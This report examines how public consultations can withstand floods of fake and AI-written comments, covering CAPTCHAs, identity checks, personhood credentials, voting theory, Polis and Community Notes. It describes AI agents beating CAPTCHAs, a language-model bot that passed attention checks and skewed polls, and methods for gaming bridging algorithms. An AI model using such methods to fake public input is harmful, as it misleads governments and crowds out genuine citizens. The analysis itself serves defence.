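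The NeurIPS authors had agreed to a rule against AI writing before they submitted, and many academics keep old versions of their papers. People who comment on a parking charge or a gas heater rule have usually agreed to no such rule, and few could produce an earlier draft. NeurIPS also counted a passage as a clear violation if AI had written it from a person's one-sentence plan, but in a public consultation that sentence may be exactly what the person wanted to tell the government.

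## Would identity checks stop fake submissions?

A strong identity check would stop most comments from invented people or under stolen names, because an attacker would need a separate verified identity for every comment. It would not stop real people from lending or selling their identities. Stronger checks also tend to make commenting harder or less private for honest people, and some of them will give up.

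### CAPTCHAs

In July 2020 the US government added Google's reCAPTCHA to a test version of Regulations.gov to keep bots out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Being Tested to Bar Bots From Making Rulemaking ‘Comments’* (2020). Anything that can solve the puzzle can get past it, and software increasingly can. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a 2025 test of three models by the company Roundtable, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of reCAPTCHA challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out.

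Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight AI agents on ten kinds of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles on a plain page, 79% on a cluttered page, and 62% of the harder versions. The researchers then checked how the agent reached its answer, for example whether it had dragged a slider in one continuous movement. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45%.

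Newer models have since replaced these, but strong models can still fail at simple puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes an account of a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. The model was told to find the shape that didn't match in a set of images, and it kept rechecking them until the challenge expired.

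Failures like this do little to protect a consultation, because an attacker can try again. At a 45% success rate, each comment takes about 2.2 attempts on average. The 16,530 fake answers that would have erased the majority in the British vaping consultation would have taken about 37,000 attempts. A website can block an internet address after repeated failures, but attackers can rent more addresses. They can also pay someone to solve the puzzles. *COGNITION* (2025) describes commercial solving services, known as CAPTCHA farms, that combine AI models with human workers.

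A CAPTCHA on a web page also doesn't stop comments submitted by other routes. Regulations.gov has accepted automated submissions through a separate channel, which at one time had a limit of 500 an hour. Software running continuously at that limit could file 720,000 comments in a 60-day comment period.

Honest people make mistakes on CAPTCHAs or abandon the form. The United Nations University cites a case study in which the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after its owner replaced the CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection. If all the extra sign-ups were genuine, the CAPTCHA had been stopping a quarter of the people who would otherwise have finished. Stricter checks on mouse movements would block more bots but could also reject people who use a keyboard or a screen reader.

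### Email addresses and phone numbers

With email confirmation, the agency sends a link to the address on the comment and counts the comment only after someone opens the link. This shows that the sender controls a mailbox. But anyone who owns a web domain can create as many addresses as they like, and software can open the links. The Californian student who filed 7.7 million invented comments on net neutrality could probably have confirmed them this way, although millions of addresses on a few unfamiliar domains would have looked odd.

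Email confirmation works better against stolen identities. The advertising firm LCX used leaked contact details, so confirmation messages would have gone to the people it impersonated, and many of them would have learned about the fraud the same day. LCX could have avoided this by pairing the stolen names with email addresses it controlled, so the check offers less protection to people whose names are used without their email addresses.

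Confirming an email address takes most honest people very little effort, though some confirmation messages will land in spam folders and some people have no email. Many US agencies accept comments without an email address, so they would have to change their rules to require confirmation.

Phone numbers are scarcer than email addresses. If the agency texts a code to each number and accepts one comment per number, an attacker has to buy or rent a number for every fake. An AI agent can still pass the check if its operator controls the number. The check also excludes people without a mobile phone, makes commenting harder for households that share one, and gives the agency a number it could trace to a person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists email addresses and phone numbers among defences that often fail to withstand capable AI, exclude people or expose private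 information.

### Government digital identity

Some governments give residents a digital identity for logging in to public services. If a consultation required this login, its organisers could accept one comment from each person and check that the name on the comment was the account holder's. An attacker would have to steal accounts, trick the government into issuing false ones, or find account holders willing to help.

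Schmitz and colleagues, who surveyed suspected AI-driven surges in demand for government services, recommend adding digital identity to the most exposed services. They argue that this would let software automatically enforce a limit per person and make hostile floods harder to carry out. It could also save honest users time by filling in details the government already holds. More than 100 jurisdictions have some digital identity infrastructure, but its quality varies widely. Building it can take years, so an agency needs to start before a flood arrives.

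Limiting the number of submissions also doesn't limit their length, so a verified resident can still submit a 200-page AI-written objection.

Identity checks are often weakest at enrolment. Many services let people register by photographing an identity document and their own face. AI can now generate realistic faces and video, and Adler and colleagues urge governments to reconsider how far they trust selfie checks that have no other safeguard. In-person enrolment makes such fakes much harder to use, but it burdens anyone who lives far from an office or can't take time off work.

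An AI agent can't break the cryptography that protects an enrolled person's account, but it could log in with the account holder's permission, write a comment and submit it. The login doesn't show whether the account holder holds the view or approved the text.

### Personhood credentials

A government login normally tells the government who is commenting. Estonia's identity card, for example, lets people sign contracts online, but Adler and colleagues note that its designers did not intend it to hide which cardholder was acting. A personhood credential would prove only that the holder is a real person. In a consultation it could work like this:

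1. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential, which they keep on their phone.
2. When they open the consultation, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential, and it doesn't reveal which one.
3. The phone also sends a pseudonym that works only for this service. If the same person comes back, the pseudonym is the same, so the agency can refuse a second comment.
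4. On another service, the same person has a different pseudonym. Nobody can link the two, even if the issuer and both services share their records.

The issuer's limit of one credential per person makes Sybil attacks harder, and the pseudonyms protect privacy. Adler and colleagues say AI can't pass as a person offline or forge advanced cryptography, and the design relies on both limits. They cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a related system that already exists.

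If an agency used the same pseudonym for a person across all its consultations, it could link their comments on vaping to their comments on immigration, so it would do better to treat each consultation as a separate service. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that people can choose one they trust, but someone with credentials from five issuers might be able to comment five times.

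A personhood credential also doesn't check the name typed on a comment. A real person could use a valid credential to submit a comment signed with a senator's name. An agency that publishes names would need a separate way to confirm them, or at least a way for victims to complain. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, a recommendation from ACUS, which advises US agencies on procedure, supports letting people flag comments falsely filed in their names and ask for their removal.

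| Check | What it shows | Effect on invented people | Effect on borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | Small extra cost | Small extra cost |
| Email confirmation | The sender controls a mailbox | Small extra cost | Stops comments that use the victim's own address |
| Phone code | The sender controls a number | Moderate extra cost | Stops comments that use the victim's own number |
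| Government digital identity | Someone used a named person's account | Stops nearly all, if enrolment is sound | Stops nearly all, unless accounts are stolen or lent |
| Personhood credential | Someone used a real person's credential | Stops nearly all, if enrolment is sound | Limits the number but doesn't check the names |

Hiding names also makes suspicious campaigns harder to investigate. If the comments carry only pseudonyms, investigators can't phone a sample of the senders unless people volunteer their contact details.

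### Could a better voting rule replace the checks?

An agency would not need to check identities if it could count opinions in a way that gave nobody a reason to take part again under another name. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved that almost no voting rule does this while also treating all the options alike and ensuring that nobody does better by staying away.

With two options, A and B, the argument is short:

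- A person who has already voted for A must not gain by voting for A again. Once A has one vote, another can't raise its chance of winning.
- A supporter of A who hasn't voted must not lose by joining in. Another vote for A can't lower its chance either.
- Once A has one vote, then, further votes for A change nothing. The same is true of B.
- A vote of 100 to 1 must therefore give the same result as a vote of 1 to 1. Since the rule treats the options alike, each wins half the time.

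The most responsive remaining rule is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a coin. The only alternatives use a coin toss even more often. With more than two options, the rule is to pick two at random, then follow the voters if they all prefer the same one and otherwise toss a coin.

No government would settle a policy this way, but the theorem shows that a cleverer formula for counting votes can't fully replace identity checks. Later work shows that slightly more is possible when voters choose a set of items. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) describes a result by Fioravanti and Massó (2024) in which each item needs either at least one vote or everyone's vote to be chosen. A park would get a bench if anyone asked for one, or only if everyone did. The one-vote version resembles how agencies are meant to read comments. If an argument deserves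 an answer once one person makes it, sending 10,000 copies gains nothing.

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, studied what happens when each one has a cost, such as the effort of opening another email account. The best rule for two options then becomes:

leader's chance of winning = 1/2 + c × lead, up to a maximum of 1

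Here c is the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter, and the formula applies when both options have at least one vote. If c is 0.15, an option with a two-vote lead has an 80% chance of winning, and a four-vote lead guarantees a win. Votes in large groups are rarely that close, so as a group grows, the rule almost always picks the option that an honest majority would have chosen.

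That is encouraging for low-stakes votes, such as a club choosing its logo, but less so where a lot of money is at stake. Suppose repeal had been worth only the $4.2 million its campaign cost. At the broadband industry's price of 50 cents per fake comment, c would have been about one eight-millionth. Under this rule, one side would have needed a lead of about 4.2 million votes before the result stopped depending partly on chance.

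The rule also fails when people share the cost of extra votes, as members of a trade association might. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such cost-sharing, and it is hardly better than tossing a coin. If c is 0.1 and each person's chance of preferring A is between one-third and two-thirds, this second rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in very large groups.

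### How many fakes can a majority survive?

Another approach is to accept that some votes are fake and demand a bigger majority. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, worked out how much bigger. Suppose that people vote for or against a proposal and that at most a share s of all the votes is fake. In the worst case, every fake vote supports the proposal. Genuine votes make up the remaining 1 − s, and half of those is (1 − s)/2. The proposal is therefore sure to have a majority of the genuine votes if its share of all votes is more than:

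s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

If a fifth of the votes are fake, more than 60% must be in favour to guarantee a majority among the genuine votes. Out of 1,000 votes, 200 are fake and 800 are genuine, so 601 votes in favour must include at least 401 genuine ones, which is just over half of 800. With only 600 in favour, the total could consist of all 200 fakes and exactly half of the genuine votes.

This protects against fakes that support a change, but it makes fakes that oppose one more powerful. If all the fake votes are against the proposal, genuine voters have to reach the threshold without them. They then need this level of support among themselves:

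| Share of votes that are fake | Share of all votes needed | Genuine support needed if all fakes oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |
| 33.3% | more than 66.7% | impossible |
| 76% | more than 88% | impossible |

The formula guarantees that fake votes can't force a change, but once a third of the votes are fake, whoever controls them can block any change, even one that every genuine voter wants. About 76% of the responses to the British vaping consultation came from bots. The threshold for change would have been 88%, while genuine responses made up only 24% of the total. A government that used this rule without first removing the bots would have left disposable vapes unrestricted, as the sender of the bot responses wanted.

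Setting the threshold also requires an estimate of s. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon suggest checking a random sample of voters. If an agency checked 400 and found that 10% were fake, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so it could cautiously assume 13% and require 56.5% support. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how well the agency can tell which voters are fake.

These calculations assume that every genuine person votes, which never happens in a consultation. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, added people who stay at home. They measured both groups as shares of the whole population, including the fakes. With s for the share of fakes and m for the share of genuine people who don't vote, a rule can protect the genuine majority and still let the genuine voters bring about change only if:

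3s + 2m < 1

Even with no fake submissions, a vote can only show for certain that most people support a proposal if more than half of them take part. If only 40% vote and all of them are in favour, the other 60% might all be against. Consultations fall far short of this turnout. Meir and colleagues mention a public vote on part of the city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

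The condition is easier to meet if voters are a random sample of the population. It then holds whenever fewer than a third of the votes cast are fake. But people who answer consultations are self-selected, so an agency could remove every fake submission and still not know what the public thinks.

### Anonymity and exclusion

Some people have good reasons to comment anonymously. A nurse may want to describe unsafe staffing at her hospital, and a tenant may fear retaliation from his landlord. One person quoted in Nextgov's *Fighting bots and comment spam* (2020) said that revealing one's identity is "a personal choice" and that people can have "very valid reasons" not to do it. An agency could check names without publishing them, but that doesn't help someone who distrusts the government itself.

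Personhood credentials answer much of this objection, but only if people trust them. Adler and colleagues treat public confidence in the system's privacy as a condition for free expression, and few people can check a zero-knowledge proof. The text of a comment can also reveal who wrote it. If only one hospital in a county has a burns unit, a nurse who describes working there is identifiable as one of a few dozen people.

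Exclusion is harder to solve with cryptography. Checks can shut out people who lack identity documents, a recent phone or the confidence to use either. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such obstacles disproportionately deter poorer and less digitally skilled people, and may not deter a determined attacker at all. They recommend digital identity verification, but also count it among the obstacles that governments have used to slow earlier surges in demand. The burden depends partly on the design. A login that people already use for their taxes adds little, whereas a new account that takes three days to approve will put many people off.

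A consultation is especially vulnerable to such losses. Someone claiming a benefit has money to gain by persisting, but someone with an opinion about a parking charge can close the page. If the people who leave hold different views from those who stay, the check distorts the result. For example, if 10,000 people are evenly split on a proposal and an identity check causes 10% of the supporters and 30% of the opponents to give up, the remaining 4,500 supporters and 3,500 opponents make support look like 56%. Without the check, it would take about 1,430 fake supporters to produce the same error.

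An agency could measure how an identity check affects the number of people who finish a submission by requiring it for a randomly chosen half of its visitors and comparing the two halves. It would also need another way for organisations and people abroad to submit, since a charity or an airline can't use a personhood credential.

### Rented identities

No identity check can detect someone who agrees to log in and submit a prepared comment, because a real, distinct person did send it. If people accepted $10 each to do this, the 16,530 answers needed to erase the majority on disposable vapes would cost about $165,000, plus the expense of recruiting them. At that rate, the broadband industry could have paid 420,000 people for $4.2 million.

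Attackers could still rent real people's identities, but this would be much harder than running a script. They would have to recruit thousands of people, any of whom might send the recruitment message to a journalist. A flood of 7.7 million comments would be practically impossible, since it would take more people than live in most cities. Identity checks would therefore push attackers towards smaller campaigns on closely divided questions, where a few thousand answers can be enough to change the result.

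Paid comments are also difficult to separate from lawful campaigning. If the marketing firms in the net neutrality case had obtained real consent in return for their free trials and cheap films, the comments could have passed an identity check, though many of the senders might have cared more about the film than the policy. A union that gives members a free lunch at a comment-writing event does something similar on a smaller scale, and most people would probably find that acceptable. Identity checks can't determine which incentives are acceptable, so that requires a separate rule about payment and disclosure.

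### Labels instead of exclusion

An agency could make identity checks optional, label each comment as verified or unverified, and report the results for each group separately. Adler and colleagues describe personhood credentials partly as an optional way for people to signal that they are real without saying who they are.

Suppose that 10,000 genuine people comment, 60% of them in favour, and that 4,000 of them verify themselves. An attacker adds 10,000 unverified comments against. If verified people have the same opinions as the rest, the agency's report would show:

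| Group | Comments | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 4,000 | 60% |
| Unverified | 16,000 | 22.5% |
| All | 20,000 | 30% |

The combined figure is badly wrong, but the gap between verified and unverified comments would give officials a reason to check when and how the unverified ones arrived. The gap wouldn't prove fraud, because people who distrust the government may be both less willing to verify themselves and more likely to oppose its plans.

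Labels have other weaknesses. Officials might come to ignore unverified comments, which would bring back the exclusion the labels were meant to avoid. Journalists might quote the combined total anyway. If an aggregator mixed both groups when it listed themes or drafted a summary, the fake comments would still influence the text. The agency would have to produce themes for each group separately, then have someone read the unverified ones for arguments the verified group had missed.

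## Can opinions be combined so that volume counts for less?

An agency can make flooding less effective by changing how it combines submissions, whether or not it also checks identities. It can list each argument once, rank statements by their support across opposing groups, or ask a random sample of the public. Attackers can still exploit the list by inventing new arguments, and the ranking by posing as opponents. A random sample is the hardest to flood, but it costs more and can miss the few people who know something the agency doesn't.

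### Reporting each argument once

An argument-based report lists each distinct reason once, with links to the submissions that contain it, and leaves out totals. In a consultation on gas heaters, the point that tenants can't choose their own heater would get one entry whether one person or 10,000 people made it, so an attacker would gain nothing by submitting copies or paraphrases. The format also suits US rulemaking, where agencies are supposed to look for reasons instead of counting commenters.

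The links let an official open the submissions behind an entry and see when and how they arrived. They also let commenters check what became of their point. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a way to produce such links for a summary written by a language model:

1. Software splits the summary into clauses of about 10 to 25 words.
2. A second model scores how closely each clause matches each submission.
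3. The system writes the clause again without the best-matching submissions. If the clause barely changes, they probably weren't its real source.
4. The report shows each clause with its likely sources and a confidence score, and participants can challenge it.

Zaghouani uses an invented consultation of 200 people on urban transport to illustrate why participants need to be able to challenge a summary. Twelve of them ask for vehicles that wheelchair users can board, but the draft summary mentions only "inclusive design". One of the twelve objects, and the system offers other wordings. Merging similar points always risks losing specific requests like this one. Nobody has yet tested the whole system with real participants.

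An attacker can respond by inventing reasons instead of repeating them. Suppose genuine commenters raise 60 distinct points and an attacker has a language model write 240 more, all plausible and slightly different. An official who reads 20 of these 300 points at random will see about four genuine ones. This takes only 240 submissions, or far fewer if each contains several points.

False claims are a worse problem. If one comment falsely states that a heat pump model failed in a third of homes last winter, an argument-based report gives the claim its own entry, next to a true one from an engineer. In a head count, a single false comment would hardly matter. An argument-based report therefore needs a note beside each factual claim saying whether anyone has checked it, and someone has to do the checking. Personal testimony is harder to check, because an official may only be able to confirm it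 by contacting the person.

The format also discards information that honest people wanted to give. If 10,000 tenants say that a fee would make them cut back on heating, the agency can judge the size of the problem from that number, as long as the tenants are real. An agency that drops the count needs another way to estimate that size, such as a survey or data on household incomes.

### A simulated attack by verified voters

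When a list of arguments is too long to read, someone has to choose which ones people see. In *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coordinated group could manipulate that choice even if every voter had a verified identity and only one vote.

The researchers simulated polls of 1,000 voters on two questions about how to respond to AI, one of which was whether to introduce a basic income. Each side had 30 possible reasons. Before voting, each simulated voter saw the 20 highest-ranked arguments from each side. Voters could then endorse an existing argument or write a new one, and could mark it as supporting or rebutting another. They measured coverage, the share of the reasons raised so far that appeared in the lists a voter saw. Without an attack, coverage averaged about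 81%.

The ranking credited each argument with its own endorsements and those of the arguments it linked to. Attackers voted sincerely, but they exploited this rule by each writing an argument with the same two reasons and linking it to the most popular argument on each side. These near-identical arguments rose up the lists and pushed others out. With 250 attackers, a quarter of the voters, coverage fell to 34%.

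Weighting each link by the share of voters on its side of the debate who made it reduced the damage. Suppose that the most popular argument has 100 endorsements and that 500 people have voted on its side. If every link passes on full credit, an attacker's single link is worth 100 points. With the weighting, the same link is worth 100 × 1/500, or 0.2 points. Coverage fell to 46% with the weighting, compared with 34% without it, so voters still missed more than half of the reasons. Even 50 attackers, one voter in 20, reduced coverage to 73% with the weighting and 65% without it.

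Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) ran a larger set of simulations in *Rules Before Oracles* and found a similar gap, 44% against 34%. In these simulations, attackers weakened their own attack when they added their names to one another's links to make the links count for more. During a flood, choosing arguments at random covered more of the reasons than the ranking did, but the ranking did better on other measures, such as how early new reasons appeared in the list.

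Each simulated voter's choice was fixed in advance, so these simulations measured what voters saw, not how they voted. The voters also followed simple rules and wrote from templates, so real people might behave differently. The result still matters for identity checks because it shows that a poll can give people a badly skewed picture of the debate even with no fake voters.

Alssadi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a novelty filter that would not promote an argument whose reasons are already on the list. It should stop this flood, which depends on repeating two reasons, but an attacker who gives a new reason in every submission would get past it.

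### Bridging on Polis

Polis, the platform used by vTaiwan, applies bridging, which favours statements with support across opposing groups. Participants agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a map and divides the map into groups.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Taiwanese conversation about whether Uber should be allowed to operate. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and the software found one group in favour of Uber and another against it. Both groups supported a statement that the government should use the challenge from Uber to improve taxis, so that passengers and taxi drivers could enjoy the same quality of service. An ordinary vote on Uber would not have revealed that agreement.

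To score a statement, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with it:

group's agreement = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and stop one or two early votes from producing an extreme score.

Suppose that 54 of the 60 people in one group agree with a statement, but only 10 of the 40 in the other do. The groups' figures are 55/62, or 0.89, and 11/42, or 0.26. Multiplied together they give about 0.23. An attacker now adds 60 fake voters who all agree:

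| Fake voters | First group | Second group | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 64% | 0.23 |
| 60 join the first group | 114 of 120 | 10 of 40 | 77.5% | 0.25 |
| 60 join the second group | 54 of 60 | 70 of 100 | 77.5% | 0.62 |

In a simple count, all 60 fake participants have the same effect, whichever group they appear to belong to. On Polis, those who join a divisive statement's existing supporters have almost no effect, while those who pass as its opponents make the statement look like common ground.

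A fake voter can't choose to join the second group, because Polis assigns people to groups based on all their votes. The attacker has to find out how members of that group vote on other statements and copy those votes before agreeing with the target statement. Polis also excludes most people who have voted on fewer than seven statements, so a fake voter that votes only on the target statement usually doesn't count.

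This takes more work than stuffing a ballot box, but not much more. If organisers let participants see the map, an attacker can click on a group to see the statements that best distinguish it, and so learn what to copy. In the 119 Polis conversations analysed in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. At that speed, one person could create the 60 fakes by hand in about four hours. The standard version of Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who deletes it can come back as a new participant. Organisers can make the attack harder by requiring a login.

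The median conversation had only 332 participants, so 60 fake ones would make a noticeable difference. Gelauff collected 271 conversations and excluded two because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. Fake participants who successfully imitate a group would be much harder to spot, since they vote like everyone else in it.

### Vetoes and invented groups

Multiplying the groups' figures gives each group something close to a veto, since one small group united against a statement can keep its score low. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, presents this as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. An attacker who controls such a group can also use it to keep a statement's score low.

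A statement supported by 54 of 60 people in the first group and 32 of 40 in the second scores 0.70. If 20 fake participants vote alike on everything, the software may treat them as a third group. If they all reject the statement, that group's figure is 1/22 and the score drops to 0.03.

The fakes could also agree with the attacker's divisive statement and reject all the others. That statement's score would fall only from 0.23 to 0.22, and it would now be well ahead of the one that most real people supported. This attack doesn't require anyone to imitate opponents. However, an organiser who looked at the new group would see 20 people rejecting almost everything and have good reason to be suspicious.

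An attacker can also affect which statements people see. Polis normally shows popular statements more often. Gelauff calculates that, other things being equal, a statement with ten agreements and no disagreements gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements and no agreements. A few fake voters who disagree with a new statement early could therefore make Polis show it much less often, before many real people have seen it.

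The groups are not very stable. Polis always divides people into two to five groups, and updates them from their previous positions as votes arrive. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, he got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations. A different division can change the scores even if nobody changes a vote. In the first example, suppose the software had split the second group of 40 into a group of 30, where two people agreed, and a group of ten, where eight agreed. The score would have been 0.06 instead of 0.23. Organisers should check whether a claimed consensus holds under other reasonable groupings.

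Some systems define groups by personal characteristics instead. The process in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used demographic segments and ranked responses by their support in the segment that liked them least. Impersonation is easier if participants describe themselves, because a fake participant only has to tick a box for age or region. This approach is safer if the organisers already know who the participants are.

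### Community Notes

The largest use of bridging is on social media. On X, volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta uses the same core method.

The software represents each rating as a sum, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain:

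predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. A note usually needs a quality above 0.40.

For example, let the average be 0.5 and the leniency zero, and put half the raters at viewpoint +0.5 and half at −0.5. If the first half rates a note 1 and the second half rates it 0, a note viewpoint of 1 and a quality of 0 fit perfectly. Another 1,000 ratings of 1 from the first side change nothing, because the note's viewpoint already explains them. If both sides had rated it 1, its viewpoint would be 0 and its quality 0.5, enough for publication. (The real calculation also pulls the values towards zero, so that a few ratings can't produce extreme results.)

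X infers raters' viewpoints from their rating histories, which an attacker can fake. Selvam and colleagues describe an attack in which controlled accounts first rate existing notes as people with different views would, then all rate the target note as helpful. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, so outsiders can work out how left-wing and right-wing accounts tend to rate notes.

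The researchers simulated 100 such accounts on real data, each rating 100 notes. The accounts ended up spread across most of the range of viewpoints. Of the notes with at least ten ratings and below-median quality, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten more ratings. If 100 ratings are enough to prepare an account, preparing nine would take about 900 ratings, and the attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes.

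In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating raises a note's quality score. The score works like the height of a trend line through the note's ratings, measured at the middle of the range of viewpoints. If nearly all of the raters are on one side, a low rating from the far end of that side tilts the line and can raise it in the middle.

The study tested only the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and delays some decisions until more ratings arrive. The researchers say X has since added defences against this attack. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well and have an interest in how secure it looks.

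Suppressing a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The code includes a filter that ignores raters who often disagree with the final decisions. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the filter failed because those raters had begun to shift the decisions themselves, and none of the truly helpful notes were published. This happened without any need for the raters to coordinate. Coordinated raters could suppress chosen notes when they made up between 5% and 20% of all raters.

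The system also held back many good notes even when everyone was honest. In Truong and colleagues' larger simulations, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished under every condition. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the figure was 1.3%. Sparse ratings probably explain much of the difference, and a government consultation would usually have sparse ratings too. Most people take part once and leave, so the software would have little data on their viewpoints.

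Bridging also works poorly on subjects that deeply divide people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings, and data on political positions in 13 countries. They concluded that requiring cross-party support leaves polarising content with too little moderation. The equivalent in a consultation would be a report full of mild statements that omitted the main dispute. An agency could avoid this by publishing each group's strongest objections beside the points of agreement.

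Software can draft a statement without harming the result if real people decide whether they agree with it. Community Notes works this way, and its approach is worth copying. Since late 2025, X has let AI accounts write notes, which human raters judge in the same way as volunteers' notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 such accounts.

### Random samples and citizens' panels

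In a random sample, the organisers choose whom to ask, so sending a million comments doesn't improve anyone's chance of selection. An invented person can't be selected if the organisers draw names or addresses from a reliable register.

A citizens' panel adds discussion. Organisers select a few dozen or a few hundred people by lot, usually adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar but measures how members' opinions change.

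A random sample can still include real people who are working with an attacker. If 5,000 of a region's million adults agreed to follow an attacker's instructions, and all of them responded to an open consultation that received 20,000 other responses, they would make up 20% of the total. In a random sample of 1,000 adults who all answered, about five people, or 0.5%, would be working with the attacker.

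That protection weakens when few people respond. If all the collaborators accept an invitation but only 5% of other people do, collaborators make up about 9% of those who take part:

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.09

Organisers can limit the problem by contacting people repeatedly, paying them for their time and making it easy to attend. They should also avoid drawing the panel from people who sign up on a website, because a flood of sign-ups would distort the panel much as a flood of comments distorts a summary.

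A panel's small size also makes it vulnerable, because someone who learns the names of 50 members can lobby or bribe them. Organisers may need to keep the names private until the panel has finished. Attackers can also influence a panel without joining it, for example by flooding a consultation whose AI summary the members will read. Ovadya and colleagues count resistance to hostile behaviour among the qualities a democratic process needs before a government or company binds itself to the result.

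The main obstacle is cost. Syed and colleagues liken the cost per participant of a deliberative poll to that of a small conference. A survey is cheaper, but *The Generative Reasonable Person*, by the law professor Arbel (2025), cites a 2004 estimate of $65,000 for each US federal government survey. Federal agencies also generally need approval from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more people. That process includes a 60-day public comment period, so an agency that wants to check the results of a consultation with a survey may have to hold a second consultation first.

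A sample also can't replace an open invitation to comment. Suppose 30 engineers in a country of 50 million adults know about a dangerous fault in a proposed standard. A random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 0.06% chance of including any of them. The engineers need a way to write in, and a single good comment should be enough to raise the problem.

The two methods work well together. An agency could collect reasons from everyone, then ask a random sample which ones they agree with. It would find arguments it had missed in the open stage and use the sample to estimate how widely people share them. Anthropic did something similar when it asked a representative group of about 1,000 US adults to propose principles for an AI model and vote on them through Polis. An attacker could still fill the open stage with invented reasons, but could not vote for them without a place in the sample.

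### AI respondents in online surveys

Many surveys recruit from online panels, whose members sign up to answer questions for money, instead of drawing a random sample from a register. These panels are cheap. Zaghouani estimates that hiring 750 people for an hour each through the platform Prolific would cost $9,000 to $11,250. But because members sign themselves up, one person may be able to open many accounts and have software answer for all of them.

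The political scientist Sean Westwood tested how well software could do this in a 2025 study in *PNAS*. He built a program that used a language model to complete surveys by itself. It stuck to an invented demographic profile, kept track of its earlier answers and matched its writing to the education level of the person it was imitating. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions that surveys include to catch bots and careless people. Westwood also showed that it could follow instructions to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

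The pass rate shows that attention checks no longer separate people from programs. It doesn't measure how many AI respondents are already in real panels, where companies also check payment details, devices and identities. But a small number could change a close result. In a survey of 1,000 people with 52% in favour, adding 41 fake opponents would turn the majority into a minority.

Agencies that use a panel should therefore ask how its members joined. A panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses is much harder to infiltrate than one with an open sign-up page. Even then, a real member can let an AI answer, just as someone who passes an identity check can let an AI write a comment. Telephone or face-to-face interviews make this harder but cost more.

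### Simulated respondents

Some researchers propose asking language models how people would answer, instead of asking people. This costs very little, and nobody can flood it with submissions. Arbel tested the idea on three published experiments about how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. He treated each new session with a model as a separate participant, with no access to the other sessions' answers, and randomly assigned the sessions to different versions of a story. Across nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced several surprising patterns in human judgement. For example, they rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, as the people in the original study had.

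The models were better at identifying what mattered to people than how much it mattered. They exaggerated some effects and understated others. This is a serious weakness for a consultation, because an agency may need to know whether 45% or 60% of people support a plan. Other researchers cited by Arbel found that models' survey answers can change with the wording of the question or prompt. An official who wanted a particular result could try several prompts and publish the most convenient answer, so the risk of capture would come from the person running the software instead of the people sending comments.

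Reproducing old experiments is also easier than predicting reactions to something new. People who use a clinic would know that a proposed bus route would cut it off, but a model can't account for this if nobody has written about it.

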